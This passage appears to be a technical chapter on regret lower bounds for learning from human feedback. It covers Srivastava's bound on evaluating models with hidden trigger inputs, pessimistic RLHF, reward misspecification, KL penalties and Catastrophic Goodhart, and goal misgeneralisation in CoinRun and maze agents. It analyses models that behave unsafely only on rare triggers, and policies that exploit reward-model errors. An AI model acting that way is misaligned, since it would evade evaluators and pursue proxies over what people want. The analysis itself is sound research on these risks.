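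The two worlds are a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on a set of *trigger* inputs. On those, the unsafe model's outputs are unmistakably different. The result uses three quantities:

- ε is the largest share of evaluation inputs that can be triggers;
- δ is the smallest share of deployment inputs that can be triggers;
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs.

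The two models' deployment risks therefore differ by at least δL, while a test input exposes the difference with a probability of at most ε. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the risk, the expected absolute error for one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested with very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. If snow makes up 0.1 per cent of the tests and half of the owner's trips, and an unsafe car has an average loss of 0.82 in snow and 0.02 elsewhere, then δL is 0.4 and the bound after 1,000 tests is about 0.037. It takes 1,000 tests on average to get a snowy case, and about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of getting one.

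A direct argument doubles the bound. The two true risks differ by at least δL, so whatever number the evaluator reports, its errors for the two models add up to at least δL. Applying the two-point method to estimation error instead of regret, with separation δL, gives a bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two because it first converts the estimate into a guess about which model is present.

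An evaluator might also search for triggers by choosing each test based on earlier results. Srivastava handles this case by placing the triggers at random, so that every new input has probability ε of being a trigger however the evaluator picks it. The bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε in place of the other bound's δ because randomly placed triggers are, on average, no more common in deployment than in testing. To get triggers that are common in deployment but that an adaptive evaluator cannot find, Srivastava makes the cryptographic assumption that whoever supplies the deployment inputs has a secret key for constructing triggers, and that the evaluator cannot feasibly construct them without it.

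These theorems concern the worst models that fit the definitions. As Srivastava acknowledges, they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain hidden triggers.

They also bound the error of an estimate, and a wrong estimate causes regret only if it leads to a wrong decision. To turn a bound on error into a bound on regret, we have to specify the choices and what each is worth. Suppose that releasing the car brings a benefit b, on the same scale as the losses, and that withholding it is worth zero. The welfare of releasing it is then b − 0.02 if it is safe and b − 0.42 if it is unsafe.

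| Benefit b | Gap from withholding a safe car | Gap from releasing an unsafe car | Minimax regret after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none: withholding is best | none: withholding is best | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| 0.50 | none: releasing is best | none: releasing is best | 0 |

In the first and last rows, the evaluator's estimate of the risk can be just as inaccurate as in the middle rows, but the best decision is the same for both cars. In the middle rows, the risk at which release breaks even lies between the two possible risks. With D₁ and D₂ for the two gaps, and trigger shares of exactly ε and δ, minimax regret is

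[ D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂) ] · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The two gaps add up to δL, so this is at most (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, with equality when b is halfway between the two risks. Srivastava's expression is thus a lower bound on the worst-case error of the estimate and, in this two-car problem, an upper bound on the minimax regret of the decision. A third option, such as selling the car only for use outside snow, could reduce the regret further.

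### Many pairs of worlds at once

So far the learner has had to settle a single yes-or-no question. Now suppose the warehouse company has three sites, each with its own rule for sorting, either by colour or by weight. The eight possible worlds, from CCC to WWW, can be pictured as the corners of a cube, where neighbouring corners differ at one site. With k sites there are 2ᵏ corners, and the figure is called a *hypercube*.

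Each new delivery brings one red, heavy parcel to every site, and the total regret is the sum over sites. In the training data, each record is equally likely to come from any of the three sites, one parcel in a thousand is red and heavy, and labels are reliable. With 10,000 records, the two-point method can compare different pairs of corners.

- CCC and CCW differ at one site, so at most 0.24 is at stake. Only one record in 3,000 can tell them apart, which leaves an overlap of 0.036 and a bound of 0.009.
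- CCC and WWW differ everywhere, so 0.72 is at stake. But a red heavy parcel at any site tells them apart, so the overlap is only 0.00005, and the bound is 0.00003.

The main difficulty is that the learner must answer three separate questions, each with a third of the evidence, and neither pair captures this. *Lecture-25*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, attributes the weakness of the two-point method to the fact that it varies only one coordinate.

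*Assouad's lemma*, from a 1983 paper by Patrice Assouad, uses all the pairs of neighbouring worlds together. Suppose regret is a sum of k parts, one for each coordinate, and part j has separation d between any two worlds that differ only in coordinate j. Let τ be the largest total variation distance between the training data of any two neighbouring worlds.

1. Pair up the corners that differ only in coordinate j. By the two-point argument, the jth parts of the regret in the two worlds add up to at least d(1 − τ).
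2. Averaged over all 2ᵏ worlds, the jth part is therefore at least (d/2)(1 − τ).
3. Adding the k parts gives an average total regret of at least (kd/2)(1 − τ).
4. The worst world is at least as bad as the average, so

   worst-case regret ≥ (kd/2)(1 − τ).

The lemma combines the large overlap between neighbours with the large regret possible across the whole cube. For the three sites, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 at each site as before, it gives a lower bound of 3 × 0.24 × 0.036, or about 0.026. This bound equals the minimax regret, because a learner can achieve it by treating each site separately.

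With ten sites and the same 10,000 records, each site has only one informative parcel on average, and the bound is 0.88 out of a possible 2.4. To keep the regret per site constant, the number of records must grow in proportion to the number of sites. If the training data contain no red heavy parcels, every neighbouring pair is equivalent, and the bound is a floor of 0.24k.

The same reasoning explains how many examples a classifier needs. Suppose there are k equally common kinds of input, and for each kind the label is "yes" with probability either ½ + g or ½ − g. Finding out which takes a number of labels proportional to 1/g², as with the coins. On average, only one example in k belongs to each kind, so the total grows as k/g². The lecture notes *CSC 665* prove a bound of this form, with g as the permitted excess error, for learning any class of classifiers that can label some k inputs in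 every possible way.

The analysis is more complicated when a learner chooses its own experiments, because the information it gains depends on its choices. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the usual argument for a learner that picks one of k actions T times, when one action is slightly better than the rest. Some action must receive no more than T/k trials, which is too few to detect an advantage much smaller than √(k/T). The proof uses KL divergence to show that the learner behaves almost like one that gets no evidence about which action is best. If the advantage is close to √(k/T), the learner loses about that much reward on most trials, so its total regret is of order √(kT).

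A two-point argument can give a lower bound that is much too low, and the clearest example is *linear bandits*. In these problems, k numbers describe each action, and the average reward is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of them. Chen, Foster and colleagues report that finding an action with a regret of at most r takes a number of trials that grows as k²/r². A general method that extends Le Cam's two-point comparison to such learners gives a lower bound of only k/r², which is too low by a factor of about 100 when each action has 100 numbers. The usual proofs of the correct rate use Assouad's lemma or Fano's method.

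## Learners that fit a reward and maximise it

The bounds so far hold for every learner. Most systems that learn from human judgements fit a reward function to the training data, then look for the policy with the highest fitted reward. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a *reward model* that predicts their choices, and another algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

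A two-step learner's regret cannot fall below the lower bounds, but it can be far above them. So when such a learner fails, we have to ask whether another learner would have done better with the same data.

### A perfect fit with full regret

Suppose people scored both placements, shelf and floor, for every parcel in the warehouse's training data. Every red parcel was light and every blue one heavy, so a reward function based on colour and one based on weight give these placements the same scores. Both functions have zero error on the training data and on any test set from the same distribution.

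On the new red, heavy parcels, the two rewards differ by 0.6 for each placement. A system that fitted the colour reward puts these parcels on the shelf and loses the full welfare gap of 0.4 if weight matters. One that fitted the weight reward puts them on the floor and loses the full gap of 0.8 if colour matters.

The regret can be large even if the wrong reward has a tiny training error rather than none. If one training parcel in a million were red and heavy, the wrong reward would be off by 0.6 for each placement of that parcel. This would add only 0.00000036 to the average squared error in training, but the regret on each new parcel would still be 0.4 or 0.8.

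Maximisation also makes the choice deterministic. If the fitted reward for the shelf is even slightly higher, the system always uses the shelf. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.4, the lower bound for deterministic learners, whereas a randomised learner can achieve 0.267.

Randomness in training can change this. A neural network's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and different seeds can produce different rewards that fit equally well. If two thirds of seeds led to the colour reward, the expected regret would be 0.267 in both worlds. Breaking ties at random can have the same effect when the fitted reward scores both placements equally. But a warehouse that trains one system and uses it for every parcel will lose either nothing or a full gap each time.

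A learner that commits to one of the two rewards never asks a person, because asking is not the best action under either. Asking can be the best action under a weighted average of the two, but only if the weight on colour is between about 0.29 and 0.4.

To see where the regret of a two-step learner comes from, let V̂ be the value that the fitted reward assigns to a policy at deployment. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that maximises V̂. Then

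regret = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive because π̂ maximises V̂, so the regret is at most the amount by which the fitted reward undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Both errors arise in deployment, so a low average error in training does not limit them. Maximising the fitted reward also tends to select policies that it overvalues.

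### When one comparison misleads the learner

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem in which the two-step learner keeps failing however many comparisons it receives. Their problem is abstract, but we can picture four answers from a language model, which differ in whether they contain jargon and whether they contain an example. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of these two features, with the paper's weights of −1 for jargon and 0.1 for an example.

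| Answer | Reward if jargon has weight −1 | Reward if jargon has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon with an example | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Jargon | −1 | 1 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Plain with an example | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column is a variation that we will need shortly. In the original problem, the best answer is plain with an example.

In n − 1 of the n comparisons in the data, a person compares the two jargon answers. In the remaining one, a person compares the jargon answer without an example to the plain answer without one. People choose according to the noisy comparison model used for the skipper's trips, with β = 1. The learner picks the weights, within a size limit, that make the observed choices most probable. It then gives the answer with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues call this the greedy policy and prove their result as follows.

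1. Jargon wins its single comparison with the plain answer with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269.
2. The other n − 1 comparisons are between two jargon answers, so they provide information about the weight of an example but none about the weight of jargon.
3. For n above 500, these comparisons are balanced enough, with probability at least 0.5, to keep the fitted weight of an example below 0.5. If jargon also won its one comparison, the fitted weight of jargon is positive.
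4. Each jargon answer then has a higher fitted reward than the matching plain one, so the learner gives a jargon answer and loses at least 1.
5. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13.

The theorem states that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The third step covers only n above 500, but the claim is also correct for smaller n. After jargon wins, its fitted weight can be zero or negative only if the example wins more than about 80 per cent of the other comparisons, because the limit on the weights then forces a trade-off. A win rate that high is most likely at n = 2, where its probability is 0.525. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.269 × 0.475, or about 0.128, for every n, and it approaches 0.269 as n grows.

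### How pessimism works

Zhu and colleagues show that a more cautious learner does well in the same problem. It takes four steps.

1. It fits the weights as before.
2. It forms a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the data. The set is narrow for features that many comparisons tested and wide for those that few tested.
3. It gives each policy the lowest value that any weights in the set assign to it.
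4. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

This is maximin, applied only to the rewards that the data leave plausible. The lowest value has a simple form,

low(π) = V̂(π) − f · c(π),

where f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and c(π) is a *coverage coefficient*. To calculate the coefficient, let x be the difference between the features of two compared answers, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all the comparisons. Then c(π) is the length of the vector Σ^(−1/2)φ, where φ is the average feature vector of the actions that π takes. If a policy's value depends on a single feature that differs in a share q of the comparisons, c(π) is 1/√q.

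For the plain answer with an example, q is (n − 1)/n, so the coefficient is close to 1 and the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. For the jargon answers, q is only 1/n, so their coefficients grow like √n. This growth cancels the decrease in f, and their penalties never disappear. The cautious learner therefore avoids jargon even if jargon won its one comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's regret is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

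The plain answer with an example never appears in the data. It has good coverage only because the linear model assumes that an example adds as much to a plain answer as to one with jargon. If S also contained worlds where examples improve answers with jargon but make plain answers worse, comparisons between answers with jargon would not show which plain answer is better.

The general guarantee follows from a chain of inequalities. If the confidence set contains the true weights, then for any policy π,

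V(π̂) ≥ low(π̂) ≥ low(π) ≥ V(π) − 2f · c(π).

The first inequality holds because the true value is at least the lowest plausible one. The second holds because π̂ maximises this lowest plausible value. The third holds because the fitted value of π is within f · c(π) of the true one, and the penalty subtracts another f · c(π). The chosen policy is therefore not much worse than any policy with good coverage, even if its own coverage is poor. The guarantee is weak if all the excellent policies have poor coverage.

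### What no learner can avoid

The pessimistic learner succeeds on the same data, so the greedy policy's failure does not by itself give a lower bound for all learners. Such a bound does hold if S also contains the world in the last column of the table, where people like jargon and the best answer is jargon with an example. The smallest possible sum of a policy's regrets in the two worlds is 1. The distribution of the data differs between the worlds only in the single comparison between jargon and plain, which jargon wins with probability 0.269 in one world and 0.731 in the other, so the overlap is 0.538. By the two-point method, every learner has a regret of at least 0.269 in one of the worlds, for any n.

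For large n, the greedy learner comes close to this in both worlds, so it is nearly minimax for the pair. The pessimistic learner has almost no regret where people dislike jargon, but at least 1 where they like it. Pessimism lowers the worst-case regret only if we have grounds to exclude worlds where the data cover the best action poorly.

The world in which the pessimistic learner does well also depends on the choice of a reference action. Zhu and colleagues allow the learner to measure every policy's value relative to this action before taking the lowest value. Doing so leaves the greedy policy unchanged but can change the pessimistic one, contrary to their remark that the resulting policy stays the same. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Here that is the jargon answer without an example, which appears in every comparison. The uncertain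 quantity is then the advantage of plain answers over jargon, so the pessimistic learner sticks to jargon. Its regret is therefore at least 1 in the problem meant to show its success.

To get a lower bound that applies to all learners, Zhu and colleagues consider every problem in which the best policy's coverage coefficient is at most Λ. They prove that for d features, with d above 6, Λ at least 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², some set of features makes the minimax regret at least a constant times

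Λ√(d/n).

The proof uses d/3 situations with three actions each. One action is a baseline, and the comparisons test the other two against it. One of these two receives only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons and is either better or worse than the other by Δ. If Δ is about Λ√(d/n), that action has too few comparisons to determine reliably whether it is better. The proof combines the situations using Assouad's lemma.

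The pessimistic learner's upper bound has the same order, so no learner can achieve a better rate on these problems. If Λ is 10 times larger, a learner needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. With Λ fixed, the bound falls to zero as n grows, because the limit on Λ excludes the worlds that would keep it above zero. For example, it excludes the world where people like jargon once n is large enough, because the best answer's coefficient there is about √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed Λ.

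If no comparison tests some feature of the best action, a learner's worst-case regret cannot fall below the bound for observationally equivalent worlds, however much data it has. In the warehouse, a pessimistic system always asks a person, because asking has the highest worst-case value. Its worst-case regret is 0.3, above the minimum of 0.24.

### Coverage and misspecification

Lee and colleagues prove similar guarantees for learners that receive numerical scores. In their setting, a *reference policy* generates several actions in each situation, and each action gets a noisy score. The average error can be small even when the error is large on an action the reference policy rarely takes.

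Suppose the reference policy takes an action with probability p, and the fitted reward is wrong by e on that action, after we subtract the average error in that situation. The errors on the other actions must then average −pe/(1 − p), so the mean squared error is at least pe²/(1 − p). If the mean squared error is at most m², it follows that

|e| ≤ m√(1/p − 1).

The error can be nearly 10m for an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time, and it has no upper bound for an action that the policy never takes.

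Both guarantees depend on an average of 1/p over situations, where p is the probability the reference policy gives an action. Lee and colleagues bound the pessimistic policy's regret by 2m√(C − 1), where C is this average for the best actions. The greedy policy might choose any action that some reward function in the model class ranks first, so its bound uses the rarest such action instead. If the best action has a probability of 1/5 and the rarest candidate has a probability of 1/10,001, the regret is at most 4m for the pessimistic policy and 200m for the greedy policy. These are upper bounds, so the greedy policy may do better. The pessimistic policy is also harder to use in practice, because it requires the reference policy's probabilities and a valid value of m in advance.

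More data reduce m only if the reward model is flexible enough. The *misspecification error* is the smallest mean squared error that any function in the model class can achieve, and it is the part of the guarantee for direct fitting that never shrinks. This error can come from something irrelevant to the choice of action. Lee and colleagues study the case in which every score includes an amount that depends only on the situation, such as the difficulty of a question.

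For example, suppose answer A always scores 5 and answer B always scores 6, and the reference policy gives A nine times out of ten. The model class contains only two reward functions.

| Reward function | Score for A | Score for B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Reversed ranking | 1 | 0 | 18 |

A learner that fits the scores directly picks the reversed ranking and loses 1 on every answer, even with unlimited data. Fitting the difference between the two scores cancels the common amount and gives the correct ranking from the same data, so the loss comes from the fitting method.

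Fitting differences is not always better. In simulations where the model class was correct but few pairs showed which actions were best, Lee and colleagues found that direct fitting led to less regret. But in a test with language model responses to 1,000 prompts, where each training prompt had 512 scored responses, fitting differences reduced regret by 10 to 24 per cent, depending on which reward model supplied the scores.

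They also give a minimax lower bound for the *agnostic* case, in which the model class need not contain a correct reward function. A simple example shows how misspecification can cause regret that no learner avoids. Suppose that no situation ever occurs twice. A familiar action is always worth 0. A rare one, which the reference policy takes with probability p, is worth either c or −c, and the sign follows no pattern from one situation to the next. A reward function that scores everything as 0 has a mean squared error of pc². If we call this error ε, then c is √(ε/p). In a new situation, every learner has to guess the sign. Averaged over all the ways of assigning signs to situations, its regret is

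½√(ε/p),

so some assignment gives it at least this much. With ε at 0.0001 and p at 0.01, the regret is 0.05 for a training set of any size. Fitting differences does not help here, because the error depends on the action.

### Labels with an unknown bias

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, applies the two-point method to human feedback that is misleading in some situations. A share α of situations are "hard". The plus world and the minus world have different best actions in these situations and agree everywhere else. A learner meets n situations and may request a preference label in each. The labels are coin tosses in easy situations and have a bias of size ε in hard ones. If γ is the welfare lost by using the other world's best policy, the main theorem states that the worst-case regret of any learner is at least

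(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

In a second theorem, the learner has a *calibration oracle*, which reports whether a situation is hard. The learner collects labels only in hard situations and takes a majority vote. According to the theorem, this reduces its regret to any chosen level η after about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) queries, counting both the hard situations and the easy ones it skips.

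Both theorems depend on how people produce the labels, but the paper's definition of this process does not match its proofs. Under the definition, a label in a hard situation identifies the better action with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the choice is between A, which is better in the plus world, and B, which is better in the minus world.

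- In the plus world, 60 per cent of labels name A, the better action.
- In the minus world, 40 per cent of labels name B, the better action, so 60 per cent name A.

The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of labels can distinguish them. If the gap is γ in each world, minimax regret is γ/2 for every n. The inequality in the main theorem still holds, but its right side falls to zero and the actual regret doesn't. The oracle theorem is false under this definition, because the majority vote picks A in both worlds and knowing which situations are hard does not show whether their labels are mostly right or mostly wrong. A few hard situations in which someone reliably knows the better action would show which is the case.

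The proofs use a different rule, under which a label names A with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. Labels are then right more often than wrong in both worlds, so they are noisy but not misleading, like the warehouse labels that were right 60 per cent of the time.

Under this second rule, the lower bound is valid if n counts the situations the learner meets. The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, so it does not show that a learner needs exponentially many queries. With α at 0.001 and ε at 0.1, it implies only that a learner must meet about 28,000 more situations for each further tenfold reduction in regret. About 28 of these are hard, and a learner that can recognise them needs to request labels only for those. The oracle's majority vote also works under this rule. But the two theorems together do not show that the oracle overcomes the lower bound, because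 Gaikwad uses the same hard situations in both worlds and the bound covers learners that already know which situations are hard.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

As a system optimises a learned reward more strongly, its true performance often rises at first and then falls. Developers usually try to prevent this with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as the language model before RLHF. The system then maximises

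E[ r̂ ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r̂ is the fitted reward and β now sets the strength of the penalty. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, start from a well-known formula for the solution. In situation x, the best policy gives action y with probability

π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ).

This policy never takes an action that the reference policy never takes, and it usually randomises among the others. Randomising can reduce the worst-case regret of a system that has fitted the wrong reward. Suppose the warehouse's reference policy chooses shelf or floor with equal probability, and β is 1.15. A system with the colour reward then uses the shelf two-thirds of the time, which gives the minimax regret of 0.267. A system with the weight reward uses the shelf 41 per cent of the time, and its worst-case regret is 0.47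 instead of 0.8. But choosing the best β requires knowing both welfare gaps, and if the reference policy never used the shelf, the penalty would prevent the system from using it.

For rewards in a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality limits how much worse than the reference policy the new policy can be:

V(π₀) − V(π) ≤ B√(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of at most 0.1B. This limits the damage to a good reference policy, but not the regret of the reference policy itself, which may be high in situations nobody considered when training it.

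Shi and colleagues compare the two-step learner with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. With unlimited comparisons, if the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy model can represent the best policy, DPO finds that policy and the two-step learner may not. If only the policy model is too limited, the two-step learner does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. In both cases the comparisons contain enough information to identify the best policy, so any difference in performance comes from the algorithms. When the comparisons fit two worlds equally well, DPO is subject to the same lower bound as any other learner.

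The penalty can also fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the fitted reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy.

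Suppose the reference policy produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t², so one answer in a trillion has a reward above a million. A new policy could produce such answers one time in ten thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward rises by about 200, because these answers average two million, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0017. If the extreme rewards are all errors, true utility hardly changes, since 9,999 answers in 10,000 come from the same distribution as before. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 200 would require a divergence of at least 20,000.

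Kwa and colleagues add that such policies exist but training might not find them. Their main positive result is that weakening the penalty raises expected utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is also light-tailed but has no upper limit. For example, if utility and error are independent and normal with the same variance, half of any increase in the fitted reward is an increase in utility.

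They also tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 random strings looked normally distributed under one reward model and were ambiguous under the other. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high reward. A policy that used the best result one per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They found no sign of heavy tails in these models, but warn that later sources of reward may differ.

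Bounding rewards rules out heavy tails, but errors can still depend on utility, and Kwa and colleagues say that they seem to in practice. In the warehouse, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but if weight matters, the colour reward still overvalues the shelf by 0.6 for every red, heavy parcel and undervalues the floor by the same amount. Weakening the penalty then makes the system use the shelf more often, and its regret rises towards 0.4.

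## What trained agents do when training does not separate two goals

When two goals fit the training data equally well, the lower bound guarantees regret in at least one of the two worlds, but it does not predict which goal a trained system will pursue. Researchers have studied that question mainly by training agents to play simple games.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin without touching enemies or obstacles. In this original version, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent gets the same reward whether it heads for the coin or for the end of the level. Reaching the end is a *proxy goal*, meaning that pursuing it leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the true goal in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

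Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random accessible places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead have failed through a loss of capability.

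Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's recorded behaviour. One averages over the goals the agent might be pursuing, and the other over the fixed tables of responses it might be following. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first explanation makes the behaviour more probable than the second does. On a 20-by-20 grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the wrong place were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers generated these paths with a script, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

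Success rates in CoinRun need a baseline, because the coin often lies on the way to the end and an agent can pick it up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper points out that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so the difference doesn't show that it was partly pursuing the coin.

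When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and more random levels raised the rate further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result when the coin's position varied less within each level. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

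Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

### Levels that distinguish the goals

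In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how many informative levels training needs. Their setup has a true goal, a proxy goal and a large set of levels, and they define two kinds of level.

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

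The *return* is the discounted total reward from playing a level. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Then, by the first theorem, if α is at most ε, at least one policy that training could find is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

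The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses at most 1 in distinguishing levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. At deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, if α is 0.001, β is 1 and C is 0.9, a policy with an average loss of at most 0.001 in training can lose more than 0.9 at deployment.

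This theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it will happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which of the nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

Their second theorem concerns a policy that minimises its worst-case regret over all levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels, including the one at deployment. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels is within ε of the minimum.

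The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels hide cheese behind one of two doors and the mouse has time to open only one. No policy can guarantee a regret below ½ on these levels. A policy that minimises worst-case regret may then also have a regret of ½ on easier levels, because doing better there would not reduce its worst case.

### Choosing training levels by regret

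To minimise worst-case regret in practice, a training procedure has to find the levels on which the current policy has high regret. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues introduced an algorithm called PAIRED for this purpose. It trains three systems together:

- the *protagonist*, which is the agent that the developers want to use;
- the *antagonist*, a second agent that plays the same levels;
- the *adversary*, which designs the levels.

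After both agents have played a level several times, PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It rewards the adversary and the antagonist for increasing this difference and the protagonist for reducing it. Dennis and colleagues show that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the adversary generates the levels with the highest regret.

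The difference between regret and return matters when some levels are impossible. The table, which ignores discounting, shows a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there.

| Level | Mouse's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the mouse's return gains as much from the third level as from the second, although the mouse learns nothing from the third. An adversary that maximises regret always chooses the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem with minimising return. In most of their tests of that approach, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary generator's levels with cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way failed even on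 ordinary levels.

### Results in three mazes

The main experiments compare three training methods.

- *Domain randomisation* draws new levels from the fixed training distribution and maximises the average return.
- *Robust prioritised level replay* draws levels from the same distribution, estimates the regret on each, and trains the agent on a stored collection of those with the highest regret.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high.

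In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL's edits could therefore produce more distinguishing levels only from those it had already found.

The second and third methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried both the highest return achieved so far on the level and the exact value from a separate program that solved it. They tested shares of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, along with none and all, and then measured the agents' returns on distinguishing levels.

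| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

In the first maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the training levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact values did well in all three mazes at every positive share tested. Agents that failed usually still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high returns under the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply lost their skills.

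Domain randomisation failed even though its agents had enough evidence to separate the two goals. They trained for 200 million steps in the first maze, with a new level every 128 steps, so if 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals, the agents saw about 15,000 of them. In principle, one could be enough, because reaching an empty corner and getting no reward rules out the corner goal. With so many levels, a learner designed only to tell these two goals apart would have almost no regret. But domain randomisation maximises an average across levels, and a policy that fails on 1 per cent of them can lose at most 0.01 of that average.

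Longer training helped only a little. In the dish maze, with a share of one in a thousand, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing agents with the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Those methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary seldom or never found one to repeat. The researchers tested agents from the corner maze on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at a few.

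The clearest failure was in the third maze. Its ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while its distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key there wasted time. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the highest return so far as its estimate of the best possible return. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance with so few chests, so ACCEL underestimates the regret on the distinguishing levels, and the adversary neglects them even though they matter most.

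### Why this does not contradict the lower bound

The second theorem guarantees low regret, whereas the lower bound for fixed data rules it out. The two results are consistent because the lower bound takes the worst case over worlds with different true rewards, without the learner knowing which is right, while the theorem takes it only over levels, with the same true reward throughout.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can use levels that distinguish the two goals once the method has identified them, and that a reliable reward signal favours the true goal on those levels. The method changes the training data by choosing these levels more often. This removes the ambiguity, just as trying a previously untried action would.

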